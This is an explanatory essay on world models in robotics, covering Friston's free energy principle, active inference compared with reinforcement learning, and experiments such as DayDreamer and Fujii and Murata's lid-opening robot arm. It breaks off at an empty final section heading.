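# Karl Friston on world models in robotics, with Tenenbaum, Taniguchi and others

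## The two papers and what they mean by a world model

A world model is an agent's internal model of how the states of the world evolve, how they respond to the agent's actions and how they produce its sensations. Suppose a household robot is sent to fetch a mug, but the cupboard is shut and the robot's camera shows only the door. A world model lets the robot estimate that the mug is probably behind the door, predict that pulling the handle will open it, and predict roughly what the camera will then show. If the mug is in the dishwasher instead, the robot has a specific prediction error to learn from.

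Brain scientists and AI researchers both work with models of this kind, mostly in separate literatures. *World model learning and inference* (Friston, Moran and colleagues, 2021) presented probabilistic models as common ground between the two fields. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (Taniguchi, Murata and colleagues, 2023) surveyed what such models had done for robots and what was still missing.

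### How the papers came about

The 2021 article grew out of an online symposium that Kenji Doya, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, organised for 10–12 October 2020. Doya (2020), in *International Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science 2020 Online*, announced a session called "World Model Learning and Inference", which became the article's title. Hiroaki Gomi of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT chaired the session. Its speakers included Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, Yukie Nagai of the University of Tokyo and Tadahiro Taniguchi, a roboticist at Ritsumeikan University. Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human cognition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the keynote, and Rosalyn Moran of King's College London spoke in another session, on AI for neuroscience. Gomi and these five speakers wrote the article together.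 The symposium also led to a special issue of the journal *Neural Networks*, with Friston and Tenenbaum among its four guest editors. The journal published the article in December 2021.

This outline of *World model learning and inference* is based on its abstract. The paper begins with the history of internal models and of probabilistic learning. It then introduces the free energy principle, Friston's thesis that self-organising systems can be described as minimising a bound on how surprising their sensations are, and gives examples of human behaviour and cognition explained in those terms. Next comes symbol emergence, Taniguchi's term for how agents form shared symbols, including language, out of experience and communication. The last topic is recent work with probabilistic programming languages, in which a model of the world is code that makes random choices. The paper reports a "striking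 consensus" across these topics that probabilistic descriptions of learning and inference are effective both for building human-like machines and for understanding human intelligence. This consensus is fairly general, so two researchers can share it and still disagree about what kind of probabilistic model to use.

Taniguchi is the only author the two papers share. Friston did not co-write the survey, but Giovanni Pezzulo, one of its eleven authors, wrote a 2022 book with him and Thomas Parr on active inference, Friston's account of perception, learning and action. The survey's field is cognitive and developmental robotics. Researchers in this field hope to build robots that explore, pick up knowledge and learn skills continuously, more like an infant than like a system trained on a large human-labelled dataset.

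Taniguchi and colleagues saw two lines of work that should help with this. Machine-learning researchers had trained world models with deep neural networks, but mostly in simulation, or with a model that they trained beforehand and then did not update. Roboticists had run many studies on predictive coding, the theory that the brain predicts its input and uses the prediction errors to correct itself. Hardly anyone had discussed the two together, so the survey begins with a shared set of definitions.

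### Prediction and inference

For the meaning of "world model" the survey cites the 2021 article, together with a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that had revived the term in machine learning. Taniguchi and colleagues divide a world model into two halves, which they write first for a world that stands still:

- Prediction: x ~ p(x|z)
- Inference: z ~ q(z|x)

Here x is an observation, such as one camera image, and z is a hidden state, a feature of the world that the robot cannot observe directly and must infer. The sign ~ means "is drawn from" and the bar means "given". The generative model p predicts observations from their hidden causes, such as which images are likely if the mug is behind the cereal box. The inference model q infers those causes from observations, such as where the mug is likely to be if the image shows a curve of white china beside the box.

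In principle, the robot could do without q by using Bayes' theorem to infer z from its observations and the generative model p. Older work in control theory and robotics did this. With camera images and a realistic number of possible states, the calculation is usually too large, so engineers approximate it, often with a neural network that they train alongside p. The z that such a network learns is a list of numbers that need not correspond one to one with anything a person would name. Describing z as "mug behind the cereal box" is a convenience for the reader.

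A kitchen does not stand still, and the robot changes it by acting. The survey's full version therefore adds time steps t and actions a:

- Transition: zₜ ~ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- Generation: xₜ ~ p(xₜ | zₜ)
- Inference: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | x₁, …, xₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The transition line describes how the kitchen changes. If the door was shut (zₜ₋₁) and the robot pulled the handle (aₜ₋₁), the door is now probably open (zₜ). The generation line describes what the camera shows of the result. Together, these two lines form the generative model. The inference line uses every image and action so far, because a single image may reveal little about the kitchen. A shut door looks the same whatever is behind it, so the only evidence of where the mug is may be an image from ten minutes ago of someone putting it away.

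This arrangement is a partially observable Markov decision process. It is "partially observable" because the camera never shows the whole state, "Markov" because the next state depends only on the present state and action, and a "decision process" because it involves choosing actions.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts work together. Suppose the robot's model gives even odds that the mug is in the cupboard or in the dishwasher. The robot opens the cupboard. Under the transition model, opening the door doesn't move the mug, so the odds stay even. The image shows no mug, but boxes hide part of the shelf. Under the generative model, such an image has a probability of 0.4 if the mug is in the cupboard and 1 if it is in the dishwasher. Bayes' theorem then gives the cupboard a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1), or about 29 per cent. The mug is now more likely to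 be in the dishwasher, although moving a box might still be worthwhile. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the same two steps in general form, predicting from the last action and then correcting with the new observation, and traces them to the filtering methods of classical engineering.

Much of the work on world models comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes, such as 1 for a delivered mug and 0 for anything else. The agent learns a policy, which here means a rule that maps states to actions. It may learn this policy with an explicit model of its environment ("model-based") or without one ("model-free").

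The survey's three formulas describe what will happen but contain no reward to specify what should happen, so the robot could use the same world model to fetch the mug, wash it or avoid it.

### Three cases at the edge

Others use the term more loosely. Zhu observes that by late 2026 it covered video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and that one could even argue that a policy implicitly contains a world model. Zhu defines a world model broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions.

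A video generator that takes no actions as input passes Zhu's test but fails the survey's. It learns from film which images tend to follow others. Given a view of a hand on a cupboard door, it may convincingly show the door swinging open. But a robot choosing between pulling and pushing needs a prediction for each action, and this model gives only one. The difference lies partly in the training data. Film of kitchens is plentiful but rarely includes a record of the forces people applied, whereas a robot's log contains both images and motor commands. Zhu treats the two kinds of data as complementary, which seems right because a model can learn from film what kitchens look like and how doors swing, and from the robot's log what its own arm does to them.

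Taniguchi and colleagues expressly distinguish world models from bird's-eye maps, such as a floor plan of the house that engineers write and load into the robot, with every cupboard at its coordinates. Early AI researchers favoured such maps, and later critics attacked them. By "world", Taniguchi and colleagues mean the world as the robot meets it. They borrow the idea from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used *Umwelt* for an animal's surroundings as it perceives them through the senses of its species. A robot with a bumper would detect a glass door as an obstacle, but a robot that measures distance by laser might not detect it, so the two would learn different models of the same hallway. The robot's world also includes its own body and the people around it, with their intentions. Because philosophers dispute whether a robot can have a subjective point of view, the survey uses the plainer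 phrase "a robot's point of view".

However, the formulas alone do not exclude the floor plan. If the engineers add a rule for what the laser should read from each spot in the house, they have written a generative model p(x|z), a kind of model roboticists have long used. The plan still does not qualify, because engineers supplied it, and Taniguchi and colleagues want a model that the robot learns from its own experience and can keep revising. An engineer's plan is out of date as soon as someone moves the furniture.

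The third case is a robot that only reacts. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built several, including Allen, which he describes in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Allen's lowest layer of control treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force, stronger for nearer objects, and moved the robot in the direction of the sum of these forces. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away. This layer estimated no hidden state and predicted no observation, so by the survey's definition it contained no world model. Brooks's point was that it worked without one.

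### Brooks's objection

Brooks held that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot that senses it appropriately and often enough doesn't need an inner copy. His robot Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from people's desks, worked this way. The part of Herbert that found cans sent no message to the part that moved the arm. It drove the robot up to a can, and when the arm's controllers detected that the wheels had stopped turning, the arm began to search. The hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and the robot would take it and carry on. Brooks attributed this flexibility to Herbert having no internal expectations about what would happen next, of the kind a world model provides.

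Taniguchi and colleagues add a more extreme example, a machine that walks with no computation. In *Passive Dynamic Walking*, McGeer described two-legged machines that, once started down a shallow slope, settle into a steady, rather human gait without active control or any energy source but gravity. The gait comes from the swing of the legs and the slope of the ground. This is limited evidence, because such machines cannot walk on level ground, as Collins, Ruina and colleagues point out in *Efficient Bipedal Robots Based on Passive-Dynamic Walkers*. Their own three robots could, using small power sources in place of gravity, and needed less control and less energy than other powered robots.

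Near the end of the survey, Taniguchi and colleagues ask whether an agent should have a complete internal model of its world. They accept that some behaviour emerges from body and surroundings without one, and call combining the two approaches an important challenge, but do not say how to do it. Brooks had left open the possibility of a similar combination in 1990, when he called his approach and the symbol-based AI of the day "somewhat complementary" but declined to pursue the matter.

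Toto, a later robot from Brooks's own laboratory, had to travel to places it could not currently sense, so it built a map of landmarks, spread over many small processes with no central store. When his colleague Maja Mataric gave Toto a form of expectation about what it should meet next, the robot could recover after getting lost. A shut cupboard poses the same difficulty as a distant room, because even if the world is its own best model, the robot cannot sense the part of it behind the door.

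Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treated Brooks's claim as a mathematical question, asking whether an agent can be good at many different tasks without having learned how its environment works. They proved that it cannot if the tasks take several steps. Their method is to offer the agent a choice and watch its first move. Suppose a sticky cupboard door opens on some fraction P of pulls. The agent presses one of two buttons, then pulls the door a set number of times. It succeeds if it pressed the left button and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed the right button and the door opens more than k times. A competent agent picks the button more likely to lead to success. As k rises, the agent switches from right to left, and the value of k at which it switches reveals P. Repeating this for every state and action recovers all the transition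 probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

The error in each recovered probability is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))), where n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence and δ measures how far its success rate falls short of the best possible. For P = 0.8 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.08 for an agent with half the best possible success rate. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the method worked well even though the trained agent failed completely at some goals.

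Richens and colleagues also proved that the result does not extend to agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the environment can be inferred from its choices. Allen backing away from a visitor looks much closer to this case than to the general one, and Herbert had a single job, so the theorem does not show that Brooks's robots needed world models. But it is evidence against the hope that they could be scaled up to take on any task without learning one.

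The theorem's "world model" is narrower than the survey's. It consists only of transition probabilities, and the proof assumes that the agent observes the world completely and never randomises. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions, though for agents that randomise the proof requires δ to be below one half. Neither proof shows that the agent uses its knowledge of these probabilities to plan. The knowledge may be spread throughout the policy, where an outsider can extract it by querying the agent repeatedly, whereas Taniguchi and colleagues mean a model that the robot explicitly trains and consults before it moves.

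## Free energy as one measure for learning, perception and action

A robot that trains its own world model needs some measure of how good the model is. Machine-learning researchers commonly use the evidence lower bound, and Friston uses variational free energy. Taniguchi and colleagues compare the two formulas, which give the same quantity with opposite signs. An engineer training a deep world model and a neuroscientist describing perception in Friston's terms are therefore working on the same optimisation problem. This equivalence covers learning and perception, but Friston's agents choose their actions differently from reward-maximising agents.

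### Free energy and the evidence lower bound

The surprise of an observation x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the agent's model gives to x. All the numbers below use natural logarithms. An observation the model was certain of has a surprise of 0, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. To find p(x), the robot would have to sum p(x|z)p(z) over every possible hidden state z, where p(z) is the prior, the probability of z before the image arrives. This sum is usually what makes exact Bayesian inference impractical.

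Variational free energy replaces the sum with an average over the robot's current belief q(z), whether or not that belief is accurate:

F = E_q[log q(z) − log p(x, z)]

Here E_q means the average weighted by q, and p(x, z) is the joint probability of the observation and the hidden state. Factorising this joint probability in two ways gives two forms of F:

- Prediction error plus regularisation: F = −E_q[log p(x|z)] + KL[q(z) ‖ p(z)]
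- Divergence plus surprise: F = KL[q(z) ‖ p(z|x)] − log p(x)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

The robot can compute or estimate prediction error plus regularisation, because both terms use only its own belief and its generative model. This is useful because, as the other form shows, F is never below the surprise, since a divergence is never negative. F equals the surprise when q is the exact answer from Bayes' theorem. It follows that −F is never above log p(x), which statisticians call the log evidence, so −F is the evidence lower bound. For a world that changes, Taniguchi and colleagues add up one such term per time step, and the regularisation then compares the inference model's estimate of the present state with the transition model's prediction of it.

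Suppose a robot gives even odds to there being a cup on a table. It then receives a blurred image that has a probability of 0.8 if there is a cup and 0.2 if there is not. The image's overall probability is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so its surprise is 0.693. Bayes' theorem gives the cup a probability of 0.8. The free energy of three possible beliefs is:

| Belief (cup / no cup) | Prediction error | Regularisation | Free energy |
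|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.693 |
| 1 / 0 | 0.223 | 0.693 | 0.916 |

If the robot keeps its even odds after seeing the image, the regularisation term is zero, but the robot predicts the image badly. If it becomes certain that there is a cup, it predicts the image best but moves further from the prior than the evidence justifies. The exact belief has the lowest total, which equals the surprise.

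In this scheme, perception means adjusting q for a given image, and learning means adjusting the generative model p over many images. If experience led the robot to raise the probability of this image given a cup from 0.8 to 0.9, the image's surprise would fall to 0.598, but other images would have to become less probable.

The name "free energy" comes from physics. The nineteenth-century scientist Hermann von Helmholtz invented a free energy for thermodynamics. He also proposed that perceivers match their sensations against an internal model, but he never connected the two ideas (Gottwald and Braun, 2020, *The two kinds of free energy and the Bayesian revolution*). Peter Dayan, Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues connected them in the 1990s with a neural network they called the Helmholtz machine.

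### Predictive coding and the free energy principle

Predictive coding began as a model of vision. In Rao and Ballard's version, each level of a hierarchy predicts the activity of the level below, and the lowest level predicts the sensory input. The errors travel upwards and correct the predictions.

Free energy takes a very similar form if the errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. If g(z) is the predicted sensor reading and σ² is the variance of the errors, then −log p(x|z) is (x − g(z))² / 2σ² plus a term that does not depend on z. With a fixed variance, minimising free energy therefore means minimising squared prediction error plus the regularisation term. Rao and Ballard's model kept a single best estimate of the hidden state, whereas the variational version keeps a whole distribution.

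The factor 1/σ² is the sensor's precision, and it sets how much each error counts. A 2-centimetre error counts as 2 if the sensor's typical error is 1 centimetre, but only as 0.125 if the typical error is 4 centimetres. The robot therefore revises its beliefs more in response to reliable sensors than to noisy ones.

The free energy principle is much broader than predictive coding. In *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2025) explain informally that any system that keeps itself within some characteristic set of states can be described as if it were inferring the causes of its observations and bringing about the states typical of its kind. They call this description "somewhat tautological", which seems fair, since a thing that stays in its usual states is by definition rarely in unusual ones. On this reading, an engineer cannot tell from the principle alone whether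 a particular robot will work. The principle does suggest a design method, in which the engineer writes the states the robot should be in as priors in its generative model and leaves the rest to inference.

In *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles*, Kenny (2025) separates active inference from the free energy principle and derives both perception and action from standard approximation methods in Bayesian statistics.

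### Choosing what to do

Perception and learning reduce free energy by changing the robot's beliefs or its model. A robot can also reduce it by acting to change what it observes. In an example from Taniguchi and colleagues, an agent expects an apple but sees an orange. It can revise its belief to "orange" or move its gaze until it sees an apple.

Planning further ahead needs another formula, because the robot has not yet made the observations it is planning for. Active inference gives each policy, here meaning a sequence of actions, an expected free energy G:

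G = −E[KL[q(z|x) ‖ q(z)]] − E[log p(x|C)]

Both averages are over the observations the robot expects if it follows the policy. The first is the epistemic value, which is how much the robot expects its beliefs to change once it sees the result. The second is the pragmatic value, in which C stands for the robot's preferences, written as a probability for each possible observation. A lower G means a better policy.

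The divergence in variational free energy (F) measures how wrong the robot's belief is, given an observation it has already made, so a larger divergence counts against the belief. In expected free energy (G), the divergence measures how much the robot would learn from a future observation, so a larger one counts in favour of the policy.

Suppose a robot can either go straight to its goal, which it is certain to reach but where it will learn nothing, or lift a lid to find out which of two equally likely things is underneath. Its preferences are 0.4 for seeing the goal and 0.3 for each of the two possible sights under the lid. Going to the goal has no epistemic value and a pragmatic value of log 0.4, so G is 0.916. Lifting the lid has a pragmatic value of log 0.3, or −1.204, and an epistemic value of log 2, or 0.693, because it removes the robot's uncertainty. G is then 1.204 − 0.693 = 0.511,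 which is lower, so the robot lifts the lid. If the preferences are instead 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, G is 0.223 for the goal and 1.609 for the lid, so the robot goes to the goal. When the two sights share the remaining preference equally, as they do here, the choice switches when the preference for the goal passes 0.5.

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), a paper Friston co-wrote, uses a similar case. A simulated agent in a T-shaped maze can go left or right, where it finds either cheese or an electric shock and then cannot leave. It can also first visit a cue that shows which side has the cheese. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it cannot work out that the cue will lead to cheese. It still visits the cue because the cue gives it one bit of information (0.693 in natural units), the same amount as the lid.

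Minimising free energy takes the information term into account only because theorists put that term into the agent's prior over policies. It does not follow from the identity between free energy and the evidence lower bound. The agent's generative model includes a prior probability for each policy, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, describe the theory's "key move" as making this prior proportional to exp(−G). In the lid example, this gives the robot a 60 per cent prior probability of lifting the lid under the weaker preference for the goal and 20 per cent under the stronger one.

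### Comparison with reward-maximising agents

Reinforcement learning can also treat the choice of action as inference. In a framework called control as inference, a variable O equals 1 if an action a is optimal in a state z, and the reward r determines the probability of this:

p(O = 1 | z, a) = exp(r(z, a))

Rewards must be zero or negative so that the right-hand side is a probability. An action with a reward of 0 has a probability of 1 of counting as optimal, and one with a reward of −2 has a probability of 0.135. The agent then assumes that all its actions will be optimal and infers which actions those would be. Exact inference is again too hard, so it maximises a lower bound on log p(O = 1 at every step). In the simplest case, where the agent can observe the state, this bound is the expected total reward plus the entropy of the agent's choices, a measure of how varied they are.

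Both approaches use a probabilistic model and a variational bound, and both turn goals into log-probabilities. One difference is that active inference represents goals within the generative model, as a distribution over observations, so a stronger preference for one observation means weaker preferences for others. Control as inference represents them in a separate reward function, which designers can change without changing the model of what the robot sees.

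The other difference is the information term. Suppose a reward-maximising robot faces the same lid, with rewards equal to the logarithms of the first set of preferences. If it plans one step ahead under control as inference, it goes to the goal with a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3), or 57 per cent. The entropy term makes it lift the lid sometimes, but only because the term favours varied actions, whether or not they provide information. A reward-maximiser that plans several steps ahead can still value information as a means to reward. In the T-maze, it would visit the cue to find the cheese, so Wilson and colleagues had to limit their agent to one step to isolate the effect. Active inference makes a difference mainly when the information would become useful only beyond the agent's planning horizon, or when nobody has specified a use for it.

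In *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020) tried to describe both kinds of agent with one formula. Friston was a co-author, and Danijar Hafner also developed the Dreamer agents, which learn by reinforcement inside a learned world model. The agent in the paper minimises KL[p(x, z) ‖ τ(x, z)], where p is the actual distribution of observations and internal variables, and τ is a target distribution that is both the agent's model and its preferences. If the agent cannot influence its observations, this divergence is variational free energy plus a constant. If τ is proportional to exp(r), the target expresses a reward. An information term appears whenever the target links observations to hidden states. Standard reward-maximising methods lack this term because their target treats the two separately.

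The result differs slightly from active inference. Suppose a robot with nothing left to learn gives a preference of 0.8 to seeing the mug on the shelf and 0.2 to seeing it in the sink. According to Hafner and colleagues, active inference would have it aim for the shelf every time, whereas their agent would try to match the preferences and see the mug in the sink one time in five. The formulas differ by the entropy of the observations. Kenny also replaces expected free energy with a divergence and likewise gets an additional entropy term.

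Hafner and colleagues also criticise the usual implementation of active inference, which scores every possible sequence of actions. Four possible actions give 256 sequences over four steps and more than a million over ten. Their proposal avoids this enumeration, and they point to the many successful methods it covers, but the paper contains no experiments.

Friston makes a stronger claim for active inference. Reinforcement learning usually follows Bellman's principle, which values each state by the rewards expected from there onwards. Friston and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that such methods are suboptimal by construction, because free energy depends on the agent's beliefs about states and not just on the states. They link this to known weaknesses of reinforcement learning, such as its need for large amounts of data. The argument seems too quick for two reasons. It assumes that optimal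 behaviour minimises free energy, which is part of what is in dispute, and Bellman's method also works if the "state" is the agent's belief. *Distributional Active Inference* (Akgül, Baykal and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 work by Malekzadeh and Plataniotis that applies Bellman-style equations to expected free energy itself.

Experiments are needed to show whether either kind of agent performs better, because the shared mathematics does not. Akgül and colleagues write that active inference had not yet brought major practical gains to the best reinforcement learning, and that most attempts had rederived known exploration methods. They then built active inference into an algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of future rewards. On seven simulated tasks with soft robots, it ranked 1.5 on average among four methods for learning speed, compared with 2.0 for a version without the active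 inference component.

This gain is real, but it can't be credited to epistemic value, because that term drops out of their derivation. The remaining terms are one for learning how the world changes, one for reaching desired states, and an entropy term. The finished algorithm explores by adding noise to its actions, which worked better in their tests than rewarding entropy. They attribute the advantage to grouping similar states, and in a small grid world the benefit appeared only where states could be grouped this way.

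### The dark room

An agent that aims to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, quiet room and stay there. A household robot that shuts itself in a cupboard can predict every camera image almost perfectly, so its surprise is close to zero, compared with at least 0.693 for the ambiguous image of the cup. Hafner and colleagues accept that minimising surprise can lead to "trivial solutions" of this kind.

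One reply is that the robot learns nothing by staying in the cupboard. Suppose it has equal preferences, one third each, for darkness and for the two sights under the lid. Staying in the cupboard then has an expected free energy of 1.099, while lifting the lid has a lower one, 0.405, so the robot lifts the lid. This does not make it seek out unpredictability as such. Random static on a television is unpredictable, but its epistemic value is zero because it carries no information about any hidden state. The reply fails for a robot that knows everything about the house, since it would find no epistemic value anywhere. Hafner and colleagues consider such complete knowledge unlikely in a complex environment.

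Friston's account gives a different reply, which holds even for an agent with nothing left to learn. What counts as surprising depends on the kind of thing the agent is. An animal that has to eat does not expect, under its own model, to spend its life in an empty room, so staying there is surprising however predictable the room is. Friston and colleagues treat harmful states as ones in which the agent is never found, and remark that there are many more ways of being dead than alive. If the robot's preferences give darkness a probability of 0.01, the surprise of staying in the cupboard is 4.6, the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

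I find this reply convincing as a defence of the theory's consistency, but in the robot's case someone had to choose the 0.01.

Torresan and colleagues, who cite a paper on the dark room by Baltieri and Christopher Buckley, likewise conclude that minimising free energy leads to goal-directed behaviour only if the agent has suitable preferences.

### Where preferences come from

Critics of reinforcement learning often point out that someone has to design the reward, and a badly chosen reward produces bad behaviour. Active inference has the same problem because someone has to specify the agent's preferences, which Torresan and colleagues write "effectively corresponds" to designing a reward function. Researchers who test active inference on standard reinforcement-learning tasks often give the agent the task's reward as an observation and have it prefer high rewards. Torresan and colleagues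 also cite a 2023 proof by Lancelot Da Costa, Friston and others that, for tasks of limited length, a recursive form of planning by expected free energy maximises reward if the preferences are set from the rewards in the right way.

How designers write an agent's preferences strongly affects both how reliably it succeeds and what it learns. Torresan and colleagues trained simulated agents to cross a nine-square grid between opposite corners, with ten agents for each of four kinds of preference. Some agents had a preferred square for every step, and others had only a preferred final destination. When the preferences covered each step and put nearly all the probability on one square, every agent succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Agents without intermediate goals succeeded less reliably, and their success rate dropped sharply around the fiftieth attempt, but they found all six shortest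 routes and learned more about how their actions worked. They might therefore cope better if something blocked a route, although the experiment did not test this.

The experiment also revealed a weakness in the score. Agents without intermediate goals sometimes rated failing plans above working ones because they had rarely tried the failing ones. By the Kullback–Leibler measure, a vague prediction spread over many squares can be closer to the preferences than a confident prediction of ending on the wrong square. Spreading the preferences over several squares reduced the problem.

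Friston explains where preferences come from by saying that they describe the states characteristic of a kind of thing. This is plausible for animals, whose bodies and evolutionary history determine which states they can survive in, but a newly built robot has no such history. In the 2025 paper by Friston and colleagues, an agent learns a small arcade game by building its model from observations alone, but rewards and punishments from the game still determine which sequences of states it keeps. Torresan and colleagues mention attempts to have agents learn their preferences, including from expert demonstrations. The designer then chooses the experience the agent learns from instead of choosing its preferences directly.

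## What robots with world models have done

In a short paper published in March 2022, *How Active Inference Could Help Revolutionise Robotics*, Friston and four colleagues argued that active inference would make robots more adaptive, safer and easier to explain (Da Costa, Lanillos et al., 2022). They expected robots to adapt better because free energy penalises complicated beliefs as well as inaccurate ones. A robot that learns only to be accurate may fit its past experience too closely, which could be catastrophic if it is assisting in surgery on a new patient. They expected active inference robots to be safer because they look for information when uncertain, and could ask their users for guidance. Their decisions would be easier to explain because the user can write a robot's preferences into its model, and each plan's score separates the value of information from the value of reaching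 the goal. The user can then see why the robot prefers a plan, and take over if necessary.

The argument about adaptability does not distinguish active inference, because deep world models trained on the evidence lower bound have the same penalty. The other two arguments are more distinctive because they depend on how the robot chooses its actions.

Most of the evidence in 2022 came from fairly small problems. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) listed controllers for robot arms and humanoids, navigation systems, fault-tolerant machines that monitor their own surprise, and a mirror test of whether a robot can recognise itself. Da Costa and colleagues conceded that nobody had scaled active inference as far as deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. They wrote that in simple environments it generally did at least as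 well, and better where conditions were changeable or ambiguous.

World models from machine learning had rarely been used outside simulation either. In their 2023 survey, Taniguchi and colleagues described two successes on real robots, one involving a precise socket insertion and the other using Dreamer, the reinforcement-learning agent that Hafner helped to develop. They concluded that each result covered a single environment and task, and that nobody yet knew what kind of world model a robot would need for more varied work.

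### Dreamer on real robots

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained four robots with the Dreamer algorithm, without simulators or demonstrations. Each robot acts and records what happens. From this data, a world model learns to compress the sensor readings into a hidden state and to predict the next state and the reward. The policy learns from 16-step sequences that the model generates, while another network estimates the rewards beyond those steps. Meanwhile, the robot keeps collecting data with the latest policy.

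A four-legged robot started on its back with no prior training. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. When the experimenters began knocking it over with a pole, it learned in another ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly. A robot arm learned to move balls between two bins, reaching 2.5 balls a minute within eight hours.

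The comparisons with model-free methods were roughly fair, since each method had the same robot and task. On the four-legged robot, a popular model-free algorithm learned to roll over but not to stand or walk. On the arm, two others learned only to pick up a ball and drop it back in the same bin. However, the walking result comes from a single training run. Although Dreamer needed no simulator, the designers still had to write a five-part reward for walking, which covered the robot's uprightness, the angles of its hips, shoulders and knees, and its speed.

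### Fujii and Murata's experiment

Dreamer explores by varying its actions, whereas an active inference robot should explore when it has something to find out. Kentaro Fujii and Shingo Murata of Keio University built a robot to do this. Murata also co-wrote the 2023 survey. In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference with a Temporally Hierarchical World Model* (2025), the robot arm faced a dish, a pot and a pan. The scene also included a blue ball, a red ball or both, and a lid for the pot. With the lid on, the camera could not show whether the pot held a ball.

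The robot learned from people who steered it remotely through eight behaviours, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan. Each behaviour took about 50 time steps, or ten seconds. The system has three parts:

- The world model keeps two sets of hidden states. Fast states can change from moment to moment, as the arm does. Slow states change gradually, and Fujii and Murata intended them to represent the progress of the task, such as where the balls and lid are. The model learns by minimising variational free energy.
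- The action model compresses a 50-step movement into an abstract action. It describes each movement as the sum of two codes, each from a learned list of eight, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 abstract actions.
- The abstract world model takes the present state and an abstract action and predicts the slow state 50 steps later, in one jump.

The user gives the robot a picture of the goal. The robot predicts the result of each of its 64 abstract actions, calculates the expected free energy of each and carries out the one with the lowest. Scoring all 64 took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when the world model predicted each movement step by step. This partly addresses the complaint that active inference has too many action sequences to score, but the robot looks only one abstract action ahead, and looking two ahead would mean scoring 4,096 combinations.

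Fujii and Murata ran 164 trials, 140 with balls and 24 with the lid. Their baseline was a goal-conditioned diffusion policy, a network that uses recent camera images and the goal picture to turn random noise into a movement. They also tested their own system with parts removed. One version had a single level of hidden states, and another scored movements without the abstract world model. The table gives success rates as percentages.

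| Method | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening lid | Closing lid | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 100.0 | 70.7 |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6 | 25.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 24.4 |
| Single level of states | 41.4 | 51.4 | 75.0 | 58.3 | 51.2 |
| No abstract world model | 40.0 | 21.4 | 83.3 | 66.7 | 37.2 |

(The 51.2 is the published total, but the figures for the separate tasks work out at about 49.4.)

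The two reduced versions are the clearest comparison, because each differs from the full system in only one part. Removing the abstract world model hurt performance the most. This is slightly surprising, because that network learns by copying the world model's step-by-step predictions. Perhaps errors build up over 50 small steps, and predicting one large jump avoids this.

Fujii and Murata compared their system with the diffusion policy on the same robot and tasks, but they built that baseline themselves. The gap nearly disappeared on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with a slider, a drawer and lights, where their system succeeded in 37.5 per cent of trials and the diffusion policy in 34.8 per cent. The full system did far better with the slider (43.8 against 1.6 per cent) and better with the drawer, but it never succeeded with the light bulb, where the diffusion policy succeeded in 52.6 per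 cent of trials.

### When the robot lifts the lid

To test exploration, Fujii and Murata put the blue ball in the pan and closed the pot, which might or might not contain the red ball. They compared two abstract actions, moving the blue ball to the dish, which was the goal, and opening the lid. The score was roughly

G = −(epistemic value) + γ × (squared difference between predicted image and goal image)

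where γ is the preference precision, a number that sets how strongly the robot cares about matching the goal. With γ at 100, G was 42,100 for moving the ball and 145,000 for opening the lid, so the robot moved the ball. With γ at 0.0001, the scores were −4.67 and −6.11, so it opened the lid.

The experimenters chose γ by hand, and the two settings differ by a factor of a million. If the other quantities stay the same, the published scores imply that the robot's choice flips at a γ of about 0.0015. They also imply an epistemic value of about 6.3 for opening the lid and 4.7 for moving the ball. Learning whether the pot holds a red ball answers a yes-or-no question, which has an epistemic value of at most 0.693, so most of the value must come from other details of the scene. The robot opened the lid, but it's hard to say that it did so to find out about the red ball. Fujii and Murata did not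 test whether exploring helped the robot complete a task.

Three months later, in the talk *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems*, Murata (2026) presented a navigation system from the same group that switches between exploring and heading for its goal without such an adjustment. The system predicts the outcomes of several candidate movements and compares their expected free energy as it moves.

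### Safety, explanation and wrong predictions

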